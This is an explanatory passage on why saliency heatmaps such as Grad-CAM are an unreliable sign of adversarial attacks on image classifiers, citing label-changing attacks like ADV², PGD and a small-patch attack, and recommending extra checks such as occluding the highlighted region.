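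Someone looking at a single heatmap, like a detector, usually has no clean version to compare it with. An odd map can have a harmless cause, such as ordinary noise or a network that has always relied on the background for that class. It can also come from an attack that did not change the label, such as the one by Pesce and colleagues.

A normal-looking map does not rule out an attack. ADV² can change the predicted label while keeping the map close to the original. Even an attack that isn't designed to control the map may leave the highlighted region on the object, as PGD did in the CIFAR-10 examples.

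The brightest point of a saliency map is also an unreliable guide to where an attacker changed the picture. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that confines its changes to a small, nearly invisible patch. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in 53.7% of cases on ResNet-50, and in more than 70% on every other network tested. A randomly chosen point would fall outside a small patch even more often, so the map may still contain some information about where the patch is.

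By this method's scoring, the network's support for the chosen class comes mainly from the highlighted region. If that region makes no sense for the label, it is reasonable to withhold trust and run another check, such as covering the region and classifying the image again, or using a different network. The heatmap cannot show whether the support comes from a real object or a perturbation, so the other checks are still needed when the heatmap looks sensible.
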